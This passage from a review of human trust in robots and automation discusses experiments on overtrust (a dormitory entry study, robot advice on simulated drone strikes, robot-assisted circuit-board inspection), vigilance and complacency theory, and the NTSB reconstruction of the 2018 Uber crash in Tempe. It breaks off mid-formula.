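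Booth and colleagues expected people to be more careful about letting the robot in than about letting it out. Among people who were alone, 19% let it in and 40% let it out. This difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people were equally likely to do either. The sample was too small to support that conclusion, because the true difference could be anything from about 15 points in the unexpected direction to about 57 points in the expected one. If people were equally reluctant to do either, many of those who refused the plain robot were probably not thinking about security. Some participants said they couldn't work out what it was for and saw no harm in leaving it alone.

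Booth and colleagues counted every admission as overtrust, because the robot had no way to prove that it was authorised. Signs at the doors warned against letting strangers in, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier. But people also hold doors out of politeness. In a 1999 American test, undercover agents managed to follow employees into restricted areas of airports in 71 of 75 attempts. The study did not have a human stranger ask to enter the same dormitories, so we cannot tell whether the students trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person. At least one student said she let the delivery robot in only so that she could share the video on Snapchat.

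In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and they let it through in 13 of those (87%). When nobody mentioned a bomb, the rate was 51%. The interviews may have produced some of this difference. The researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused only why they refused. The first question prompts people to list dangers, including ones that occurred to them afterwards. The difference was also not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

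If some of these people did suspect a bomb when they opened the door, they were relying on other people as much as on the robot. Booth and colleagues suggest they may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since dormitories have staff and guards. One student did run to fetch the security guard, who knew about the study and let the robot in.

### Odd requests from a faulty robot

In the 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, people complied with a home companion robot despite its staged faults. The robot's odd requests included throwing away private letters and pouring orange juice into a flowerpot. The experiment is also relevant to the role of the experimenters.

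According to Booth and colleagues, people were less willing to do things they could not undo. Accounts conflict on the requests involving private information. Aroyo and colleagues report that people leaked information at the robot's request, but Booth and colleagues say that nobody carried out a task that breached digital privacy. The evidence on letters and orange juice is therefore safer to use than any claim about privacy.

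People who poured juice on a plant in Salem's experiment may have thought that the researchers wanted to see it done or could replace the plant. Robinette and colleagues suggest that their own participants abandoned a faulty robot more quickly because they were concentrating on escape. This is plausible, since people given an odd request have no goal of their own to protect. But Robinette and colleagues also point out that their robot was virtual, while Salem's experiment took place in a real setting, so the task was not the only difference.

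In experiments, people may comply more with a robot that is physically present. Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more likely to follow an odd instruction, such as throwing books into the trash, from a robot in the room than from the same robot on a screen. Later studies have not consistently found physical robots to be more persuasive.

### Advice about whether to kill

The robots at the dormitory and in the smoke gave no sign of how often they were right. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) controlled how often a robot was right by making its advice random. In two experiments, people on a simulated drone mission had to decide whether each target was an enemy or a civilian.

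In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. A tick on an image meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After the robot agreed or disagreed, participants identified the target and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

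To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

The humanoid robot followed a script, with no hidden person controlling it, and could not process the images. It told participants that it was programmed to analyse such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It disagreed with them in half of the trials, whether or not they were right.

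| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their identification when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

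The drops in accuracy of about 18 and 24 points apply only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 trials, accuracy would have fallen to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, which is still a large drop from following advice that contained no information.

When the robot disagreed with them, people in both experiments were less likely to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. People who kept their answer had started out more confident (about 66 out of 100 in Experiment 1) than people who switched (about 49). Those who switched were no more confident afterwards in Experiment 1 and only slightly more confident in Experiment 2. They seem to have treated the robot's answer as a better guess than their own rather than as authoritative.

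### Did the robot's body or manner matter?

In Experiment 1, half of the participants sat two metres from RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and half saw it projected at the same height. Holbrook and colleagues found no effect of physical presence on participants' identifications, decisions about firing or confidence, but participants rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.1 versus 3.9 out of 5).

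This null result is imprecise. The interval for how much physical presence changed the influence of a disagreement runs from about a quarter of the odds of switching to more than three times the odds, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The robot also had no physical task. A body might matter more when the robot is lifting a patient or standing between someone and the exit.

Experiment 2 compared three virtual robots: the humanoid, with its gestures, facial expressions and spoken reactions; a machine with cameras that spoke the same words; and a text-only version of that machine, which displayed its verdict in a text box after explaining the task. When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their identifications in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only version. People therefore changed their answers three or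 four percentage points more often when the robot talked, but no more often when it also had a human shape.

Pressure from the talking robots probably did not cause most of the switching. Those robots thanked people for changing their minds or repeated that they disagreed, but people in the text-box condition, who saw only a text box, still switched in nearly two-thirds of cases.

### When switching makes sense

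A person who changes her answer because a robot disagrees isn't necessarily being foolish. Suppose she is right with probability *p* and believes that the robot is right with probability *q*. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that it is the robot is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

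This is above one half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time should think there is a 78% chance that the robot is right when they disagree. She should then switch to the robot's answer whenever they disagree, unless she is unusually sure of her own answer. Her reasoning would be sound but based on a badly wrong belief about the robot, which was actually right half of the time, so the true chance was 28%.

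Participants seem to have held that belief. In Experiment 2, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), and their own 2.85. Those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves switched more often. They gave these ratings after the task, though, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

Nobody told participants whether their answers or the robot's were correct. Holbrook and colleagues chose this design because people who make such decisions in real life often don't learn the outcome in time. It also left participants with almost no way to correct an exaggerated view of the robot, since their only clue was how often it agreed with them. The robot disagreed half of the time, and Holbrook and colleagues note that people might have inferred from this that it was faulty.

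But 12 trials are too few for that. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot 90%, they should agree on about eight of the 12 trials. By chance, they would agree on six or fewer in about one session out of six. A participant who noticed six disagreements could reasonably have blamed her own memory, especially since she had found the task hard.

The experimenters also created some of the belief. They introduced the robot as a partner that would give its independent assessment, and the robot falsely claimed it could process the images. Participants had little reason to suspect that a university would give them a partner that guessed at random. So the experiments are good evidence that people start with high expectations of such a machine and act on them when lives appear to be at stake. They don't test whether people would keep deferring to it after seeing it make mistakes.

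Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task looks nothing like real military target identification, and they call for studies with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. However, the main result held in a second experiment with an older and more varied group, so it probably does not depend on the participants being students.

### Robots that people wrongly reject

Undertrust can also be fatal. If a guide robot has detected that fire is blocking the main staircase, a person who ignores the robot may walk into the fire. Researchers who study decision software use the term "algorithm aversion" for one form of undertrust, in which people reject advice from a program that would do better than they would, often after seeing it make a mistake.

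An experiment can show the same thing with a robot only if the robot makes a visible mistake and is still better than the alternative. The evacuation simulations don't meet both conditions. In the mazes, a robot that failed in the first round always failed again in the second, so the people who abandoned it were right. In the office, people were hardly worse off for rejecting the robot, because the exit sign offered a route about as short. Of the 149 people who didn't follow the robot across all versions of that experiment, 126 went to the nearby marked exit and only five failed to get out.

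The mazes showed smaller signs of undertrust. In the bonus version, a robot led 30 people straight to the exit, but five of them chose to go without it the next time. Three of the five had no complaint about the robot and wanted to try for themselves, which is disuse but not really distrust. The 30% who refused an untested robot in the emergency version came closer to rejecting robots on principle, but two of the three kinds of robot in the experiment performed badly, so many of these people were better off without one.

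Holbrook and colleagues' published figures give a rough count of both errors in each experiment, if we assume that participants' first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall. On that assumption, the robot in Experiment 1 was wrong in about 72 of every 100 disagreements, and people followed it in about 38 of those 72. It was right in the other 28, and people rejected its answer in about 8 of them. In Experiment 2, people followed the robot when it was wrong in about 46 of every 100 disagreements and rejected its answer when it was right in about 13.

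The second set of numbers is less certain because it implies that people gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones, while Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. Participants may have started out more accurate than usual in those trials. Even so, following wrong advice was clearly the more common error in both experiments.

That was partly because the robot gave so much wrong advice. Suppose people accepted wrong corrections and refused right ones at the same rates as in Experiment 1 (53% and 28%), but the robot was right 95% of the time. In 100 decisions, it would correctly contradict them about 27 times and wrongly contradict them about 4 times. They would refuse seven or eight of the right corrections and accept about two of the wrong ones, so undertrust would cause most of the mistakes. Experience with such a robot would probably change how people respond, but error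 counts would still depend heavily on how often the robot is right.

The famous experiments are limited evidence of which error is more common, because they mainly measured overtrust. The main smoke experiment tested whether people would follow a robot after it had given them reason to doubt it. Nobody in it could reject a robot whose directions were clearly the only safe ones. In the dormitory experiment, every plain or delivery robot that students admitted counted as overtrust, and students could not turn away an authorised robot by mistake because there wasn't one.

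Researchers can count both errors more easily in software studies, because they can collect many decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with question-answering programs built on language models such as GPT-4.1. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two programs and then settled on a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases, so undertrust was the more common error. When one program repeated the team's own wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time.

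The balance was different when teams had to decide in advance whether to let a program answer on its own. They could silence a program for the rest of a game. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of these decisions came too late, meaning the team relied on the program for too long, and 18% came too early. The early decisions were further from the best moment, missing it by almost ten questions on average. One strong team silenced its programs so eagerly that it lost points.

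The second kind of decision is closer to what people face with robots that act continuously, such as automated cars. But the trivia players were experts at their task, risked only points and could see how often the programs were right. On questions with suggestions, their inaccurate answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. A visitor who first meets a guide robot during a fire has had no such practice, so the trivia results are weak evidence about how often she would wrongly refuse to follow it.

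## How does working with a robot change human vigilance?

People may follow a robot when it is wrong, either because they believe it or because they didn't look closely enough to notice the mistake. Three processes can make people look less closely. Attention declines the longer someone watches for a rare event. People who have other work to do pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. People may also put less effort into a task when they share it with a partner, which psychologists call social loafing.

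The packer in the brake factory could miss a cracked casting in any of these ways. She may have been tired after watching castings go by for two hours. She may have been filling in delivery forms because the robot arm is nearly always right. Or she may have turned the casting over in her hands without really examining it, because the arm had already inspected it. The reason matters because a break would help a tired packer but not one who has too many forms to fill in. Many experiments record only that people missed something, so researchers need other evidence to work out why.

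### Watching for rare events

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. The dial gave no advice, so overtrust can't explain the decline.

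People who report fewer events late in a watch may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory can separate the two. Suppose a packer inspects castings by eye. In her first half hour she flags 84% of the cracked castings and 5% of the sound ones. In her third half hour she flags 69% and 1.6%. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is about 2.6 in both periods, so she can tell cracked castings from sound ones as well as before. Her bias, *c*, has risen from about 0.3 to 0.8, which means she now needs more evidence before she flags a casting. That makes some sense if she has learned that cracks are rare, but she will let more cracked castings through.

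### Turning to other work

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) as the first empirical evidence of complacency. In a flight simulation, participants who were not pilots steered to keep a moving target centred, managed fuel and watched for engine malfunctions. They detected more than 70% of the malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but far fewer when software monitored the engines and they had to catch whatever it missed while steering and managing fuel. Detection did not drop in this way when supervising the software was the only task.

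This last result is good evidence that complacency differs from the vigilance decrement. If watching the software for a long time had caused the misses, people should also have missed failures when they had nothing else to do.

The experiment also compared constant with changing reliability. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant software were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose software kept changing. Constant reliability seems to encourage people to monitor less, even when the software isn't particularly reliable. If the same is true of robots, a supervisor may check an inspection arm with a constant error rate less often than one whose error rate varies, even if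 both make the same number of errors in a shift.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced these results with a computer simulation of an operator, built from simple connected units. The simulated operator showed the basic complacency effect, responded to changes in reliability and task complexity, and recovered when the automation occasionally handed control back. This somewhat supports the idea that ordinary learning could produce complacency, though a different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

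### The attentional theory

Parasuraman and Manzey used results like these in their 2010 theory, which explains both complacency and automation bias by where people direct their attention.

The theory starts with a tendency to monitor too little, called complacency potential. This tendency depends partly on the machine, including how reliable and consistent it is, and partly on the person's attitude to automation. It has little effect when the person has nothing else to do, but when other tasks compete for their attention, they shift some of it away from the machine. They may look at the machine less often, or look as often but take in less. Either way, their knowledge of what the machine is doing goes out of date, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

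If the machine is right, she loses nothing and finishes more of her other work, which strengthens her tendency to look away. If it is wrong, she may overlook a problem it failed to flag, or accept bad advice that a closer look would have exposed. Noticing an error makes her less likely to look away, but a reliable robot makes few errors, and any she misses look to her like more successes. Similarly, the safari travellers' trust in the cat-feeding robot rose while no bad news reached them.

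The evidence is strongest for the shift of attention. Several eye-tracking studies that Gouraud and colleagues review found that operators looked less often at the original information when automation was handling it. There is also evidence that people can look without taking much in. In a 2012 study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people using a decision aid opened the information they needed to detect its error, but they missed the error and afterwards did not know what the information had been. The feedback part of the theory is harder to test because researchers would need to follow people through months of good performance and then a failure.

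Operators can also stop paying attention to a machine when they have no other work to do. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that operators may use the attention that automation frees for unrelated thoughts, known as mind wandering. In the studies they review, people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time, and more often when a task was monotonous, easy or long. They leave open whether complacency leads to mind wandering or results from it. Their suggestion qualifies the finding that people with a single task monitored well, because those people were in short laboratory sessions and a night guard supervising a patrol robot has much more time to get distracted by other thoughts.

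### Experienced operators

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where the automation is an autopilot or an air traffic display rather than a robot with learned behavior.

In a flight simulator study, Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals during the approach to landing what they were thinking about. When more of the flying was automated and the pilots had nothing to do, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported that most of the pilots they studied looked at the display naming the autopilot's current mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Both studies tested professionals at their own job, which makes them more relevant to skilled robot operators than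 experiments with students.

Real incidents suggest the same thing, although they are harder to interpret. Mosier and colleagues examined reports to NASA's aviation safety database and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents that involved suspected over-reliance on automation. Because the figure covers only those incidents, it doesn't show how often pilots lose track of a working autopilot. In the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, everyone in the cockpit was busy with a minor problem with an indicator light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

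There is less evidence about people who work beside robots. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022) reviewed 61 papers on people who share a workspace with a robot. It found that people who trust a robot more tend to give it more tasks and supervise it less. But the typical study had only about 21 participants, and few papers reported how people's states of mind affected the work. Looking away also has different consequences than it does in a cockpit, because a person who loses track of the robot's arm may be standing in its path when it moves.

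### How often should people check?

Moray's objection applies to most of these findings, because people who check less are complacent only if they check less often than is best. To find the best rate, we have to work out what a check is worth.

Suppose the robot arm has just passed a casting. Let *p* be the probability that the casting is cracked, *d* the probability that the packer would spot the crack if she looked, and *L* the loss if a cracked part leaves the factory. The expected benefit of a check is

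*p* × *d* × *L*

and the check is worth making if this is more than it costs. In an invented example, one casting in 1,000 is cracked, a cracked part that gets out costs an average of $50,000 in harm, and a check costs ten cents of the packer's time.

| Cracked castings the robot misses | Cracks the packer spots when she checks | Expected benefit of one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 40 cents |
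| 1 in 100 | 10% | 5 cents |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 4 cents |

With the less reliable robot and an alert packer, every casting is worth checking. If engineers improve the robot so that it misses one crack in 1,000, checks are no longer worth making, and a packer who stops checking isn't complacent. When the packer spots only 10% of cracks, her checks aren't worth making either, but the factory shouldn't simply abandon them. If a rest would bring her back to 80%, each check would be eight times as valuable.

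The calculation is different for a fault that lasts until somebody finds it, such as oil on the camera lens. Suppose such faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, each does *L* dollars of damage per hour, a look at the lens costs *c* dollars, and the packer looks every *T* hours. On average, a fault starts halfway between two looks, so it lasts for *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is about

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

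which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / λ*L*)

Suppose the lens of a robot's camera gets dirty once every 200 hours on average, a dirty lens costs $100 an hour, and each check costs the operator $1. She should check the lens every two hours. If a better seal keeps the lens clean for 20,000 hours on average, she should check it every 20 hours. The camera is now 100 times more reliable, but she should check it only ten times less often, so reducing her checks in proportion to the improvement would leave far too few.

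Poor detection also has the opposite effect here, making it worth looking more often. If she notices the oil only half the time, she should look about every 70 minutes instead of every two hours. An oil fault she misses will still be there at her next look, whereas a cracked casting she misses is already in the box, where she won't see it again.

These formulas assume that the packer knows how often the robot fails. She may not, especially after a software update, and checking is one way to find out. A check that finds no fault can therefore still be useful, so people should check a new or changed robot more than the formulas suggest.

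The 1993 experiment clearly shows that people shifted their attention, but by this standard it is weaker evidence that they shifted too much of it. The software missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so it surely needed a lot of checking, but nobody can calculate how much without agreement on how serious a missed malfunction is compared with bad steering.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

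Two inspections should catch more defects than one, unless the second inspector relaxes because of the first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people search less carefully when a robot has searched first than when they work alone. They had 44 students look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, and analysed the results of 42. The published averages are consistent with 22 people working alone and 20 working after the robot.

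Participants watched Panda, an industrial robot arm, move a webcam from board to board, then sat down behind a partition, where they could still hear it working. The inspection was staged, and the experimenters had chosen in advance which defects to mark in red. They asked participants in the team condition to find any defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks. The other participants searched the same images without marks and believed the robot was working separately on other boards.

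Each image was blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. Each of the four blocks contained 80 images with 24 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last, so it marked 91 of 96 overall, or 94.8%.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five missed defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of the board area, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Cymek and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in area or search time. These comparisons left out the last block, though search times in that block were also at the same level. The groups also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and feeling of responsibility for the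 task.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the team kept moving the mouse over the boards as usual but paid less attention to what they saw, much as the pilots looked at the mode display without noticing the wrong mode. If they are right, a factory manager who timed the inspectors or filmed their hands would see nothing wrong.

We can calculate how much the lower attention would matter by multiplying the robot's miss rate by the person's.

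| Who inspects | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Robot alone | 5.2% |
| Person alone | about 15% |
| Both, if people checked as well as they did alone | about 0.8% |
| Both, as observed | about 1.8% |

The figure for a person alone comes from the same five defects. Out of 10,000 defects, about 80 would get past both the robot and the person if people stayed as attentive as they were alone. At the observed rate, about 177 got past, so the drop in attention more than doubled the number missed. The person still caught about two-thirds of what the robot missed, which made the second check well worth having, though it did not work as well as an independent inspection.

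The test is coarse because it has only five defects, so each one found or missed changes a person's score by 20 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.1 to 1.8 defects, so the true effect could be tiny or about twice as large as observed. The reported *p* value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The researchers had predicted that direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06 or 0.07.

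The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers advertised two studies, one on human-robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so that people would know whether they would be working with a robot. People who signed up for the visual inspection study may have been keener on inspecting images.

The rarity of the defects could also explain the difference. Before the last block, people in the team had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect, while people working alone had found defects regularly from the start. Since people tend to miss rare targets, those in the team might have missed more defects even with no partner and no loss of motivation. An experimenter could test this by adding a group who work alone on boards with no defects in the first three blocks and five in the last. If this group missed as many as the people in the team did, rarity would be enough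 to explain the difference without social loafing.

Earlier research on teams still makes social loafing plausible. Loafing tends to be stronger when nobody can identify each person's contribution, when contributions overlap and when the partner does good work. All three conditions apply to an inspector who rechecks an accurate robot's work. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked chemical products in turn. The second person learned that the first was almost faultless, then visibly reduced their effort by checking less and less often, and missed more defects than people working alone.

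In a 2020 experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. People who worked with the robot tended to report less effort, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. These results may differ from those of Cymek and colleagues' inspection experiment because filling bags is easy to do and count, while half-hearted inspection is hard to notice. Cymek and colleagues call for a replication with more people and a measure of mental effort, such as brain activity. They also suggest testing software without a body, since their experiment doesn't show that the robot arm itself made people less attentive.

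### Can a robot's presence keep people alert?

A robot beside an inspector could also make her more attentive. People often do simple or well-practised tasks better when others are present, which psychologists call social facilitation. One explanation, distraction-conflict theory, is that another person's presence competes with the task for attention. According to *A replication of Triplett’s ‘social facilitation experiment’* (2025), the theory holds that this conflict narrows people's focus. Narrower focus helps with tasks that depend on a few central cues, because people screen out the rest, but it harms performance on tasks that require many cues.

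Researchers often test how the presence of others affects attention with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the letters in a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. The meaning of the word slows them down, and a smaller delay indicates better control of attention. *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance* (Garcia-Marques and Fernandes, 2024) combined 33 studies with 1,766 participants and found that the presence of other people reduced the delay. The reduction was larger when the others were paying attention, but an audience explicitly evaluating the participants had no effect.

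In 2018, Nicolas Spatola and colleagues tested how people perform with a humanoid robot watching them. According to Futurism, 58 young adults did the Stroop task alone, then repeated it either alone or with the robot in the room. Those with the robot had already met it, and it had been either friendly or unpleasant to them. Inverse's *Early Evidence Suggests Robots Would Make Mean, Effective Teachers* reports that the robot watched them for more than half of the second test, and that only people with the unpleasant version improved significantly. This may be because people keep an eye on a robot that seems hostile and so have to concentrate harder on the task. With fewer than 20 people in each group on average, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Spatola rejected putting threatening robots in classrooms and warned that nobody knows their long-term effects.

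A later experiment, *Effects of gentle and rude vitality forms in social robots on humans* (2025), found an advantage for a gentle robot. In it, 29 people handled several tasks at once while a humanoid robot, moving either gently or rudely, advised them on two of the tasks. With the gentle robot, people did better at following spoken instructions and at a tracking task that needed continuous attention. Their facial expressions also suggested a better mood and less mental strain. These findings don't directly contradict the earlier Stroop result, because a narrow focus helps on the Stroop task, while juggling several tasks requires a wide one. The robot's manner made no detectable difference to how well people monitored a system for changes, the task closest to what a robot supervisor does, though a study of this size could easily miss an effect.

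Workers near a robot also need to be able to stop their own movements quickly. *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* (Siri, Abubshait and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which people had to respond quickly but cancel the response if they received a stop signal. Earlier research had found that people stop more slowly with a human partner. A humanoid robot did not slow their stopping, and it seemed to improve it when they perceived the robot as monitoring them. In one experiment, the robot's cameras were switched off to help separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the robot's presence alone.

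Other work has found harm or no benefit. Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues report that a humanoid's presence can impair performance on an attention task (*The Presence of a Humanoid Robot Can Be Detrimental to Human Performance*). Cavicchi, Abubshait and colleagues (2025), in *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?*, review experiments in which people responded to one colour and left the other to a partner. The position of the coloured circle interfered with people's responses just as much when the partner's hand on the screen was robotic as when it was human. Cavicchi and colleagues infer that people keep the partner's half of the task in mind, so dividing the work doesn't reduce their mental load.

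None of this is good evidence that a robot could keep a supervisor alert through a shift. The Stroop task requires a response every few seconds, whereas a supervisor may wait weeks for a failure. Garcia-Marques and Fernandes also found that the presence of others helped less in studies with more trials. If a robot's presence works the same way, it would be least useful during long watches, when people most need help. A robot that narrowed a supervisor's focus could even do harm if she has to watch several machines. To test whether a robot helps, experimenters would have to ask people to watch for rare failures for hours, some beside a robot and others alone, and compare how many failures each group detects.

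### Where the robot looks

Several experiments suggest that people use a robot's gaze selectively. Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, had 49 people sort coloured cubes opposite iCub, a child-sized humanoid. Two bars on a screen showed different mixtures of blue and yellow, and participants had to put a blue cube, for example, on the side of the bluer bar. Before they could move, the pre-programmed robot turned its head and eyes towards one side. It looked at the correct side 80% of the time for 24 people and half the time for the other 25. In the hard trials, the bars' colour mixtures differed by no more than four percentage points.

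The direction of the robot's gaze affected errors only among people with the reliable robot, and only on the hard trials. On those trials, they made fewer errors when it looked the right way than when it looked the wrong way. People thus relied on the robot when it was usually right and they needed help, which is roughly how people should treat an adviser. But this reliance meant that the robot's occasional wrong glances could mislead them. Participants received feedback after every trial, unlike those in Holbrook's simulated drone missions, and this probably helped them learn how reliable the robot's gaze was.

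In the second experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues, people took part in a handover task in which a sound indicated which object to expect. They responded faster to a target where the robot was looking only if the robot was looking at the expected object, and eye tracking confirmed that their attention had shifted. They largely disregarded the robot's gaze when it was directed at a different object.

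A robot that looks at people instead of the work may distract them. In a 2021 study, people playing a game against the robot iCub took longer to decide when it looked at them (IIT, *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*). IIT, the Italian research institute that developed iCub, notes that such social signals might be distracting in a factory or in air traffic control. Spatola and Huguet found a similar effect in an attention task with distracting symbols on either side of the target. The symbols interfered more when a robot looked straight at the participant than when it looked away, and a glance towards the correct answer helped. Both effects depended on how much participants attributed human traits to the robot.

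Other parts of a robot's body can also affect attention. In *Collaborating with a robot biases human spatial attention* (2025), people spent four minutes on a cutting task with iCub, then watched for targets on a screen, sometimes with the robot's hand beside it. Working with the robot biased where they directed their attention.

In the experiment most clearly relevant to factories, published by Linda Onnasch and Clara Hildebrandt in 2021, people worked with an industrial robot that had either a humanlike or a plain design. The humanlike design drew their attention away from the task. It did not make them trust the robot more, and they perceived the humanlike robot as less reliable. A packer who is looking at the robot's face may miss a crack in a casting, or may not pull her hand away from the moving gripper in time.

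## What has overreliance done on the road and in weapons systems?

Investigators have linked several deaths in automated cars and in air defence to people relying too much on a machine. The stakes in these cases were higher than any experimenter could impose, but nobody varied one factor at a time as an experiment would, so it is harder to tell overtrust from poor training, a bad display or too little time.

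### Three kinds of automated car

In a supervised car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2. Examples include Volvo's Pilot Assist, Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The car may make a mistake without warning, so the driver needs vigilance in the strict sense of sustained attention.

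A takeover (Level 3) car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver doesn't have to spot hazards and may look away until the car requests a takeover. Under a United Nations regulation, she normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop. She has to stay awake, notice the request and quickly make sense of a road she has not been watching.

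A Level 4 car needs no driver within its service area. Remote staff may respond to help requests from many cars, for example about whether to go round a parked lorry. They don't watch any one road for long, so they have to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images. They may never hear about a mistake that the car's software has not detected.

Companies developing driverless cars often put an employee in the driver's seat. Until the car can drive without her, she has the same job as the driver of a supervised car, and she does it for a whole shift, often on the same few streets.

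### The Tempe crash

Rafaela Vasquez was a safety driver for Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was alone in a Volvo modified to drive itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

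| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
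| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but its software failed to predict her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

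Uber had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began, so the design depended on her already watching. If the software still predicted a collision after the delay and its permitted braking could not prevent one, the car would only slow down gently.

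Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The camera did not show the phone, so investigators inferred what she was looking at from where she had put it and from the streaming records.

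An attentive driver could probably have stopped. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, with Herzberg in the next lane and streetlights on. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have avoided her. This seems cautious, because it subtracts the whole time the car needs to stop, although a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at full speed. The stopping distance is

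*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

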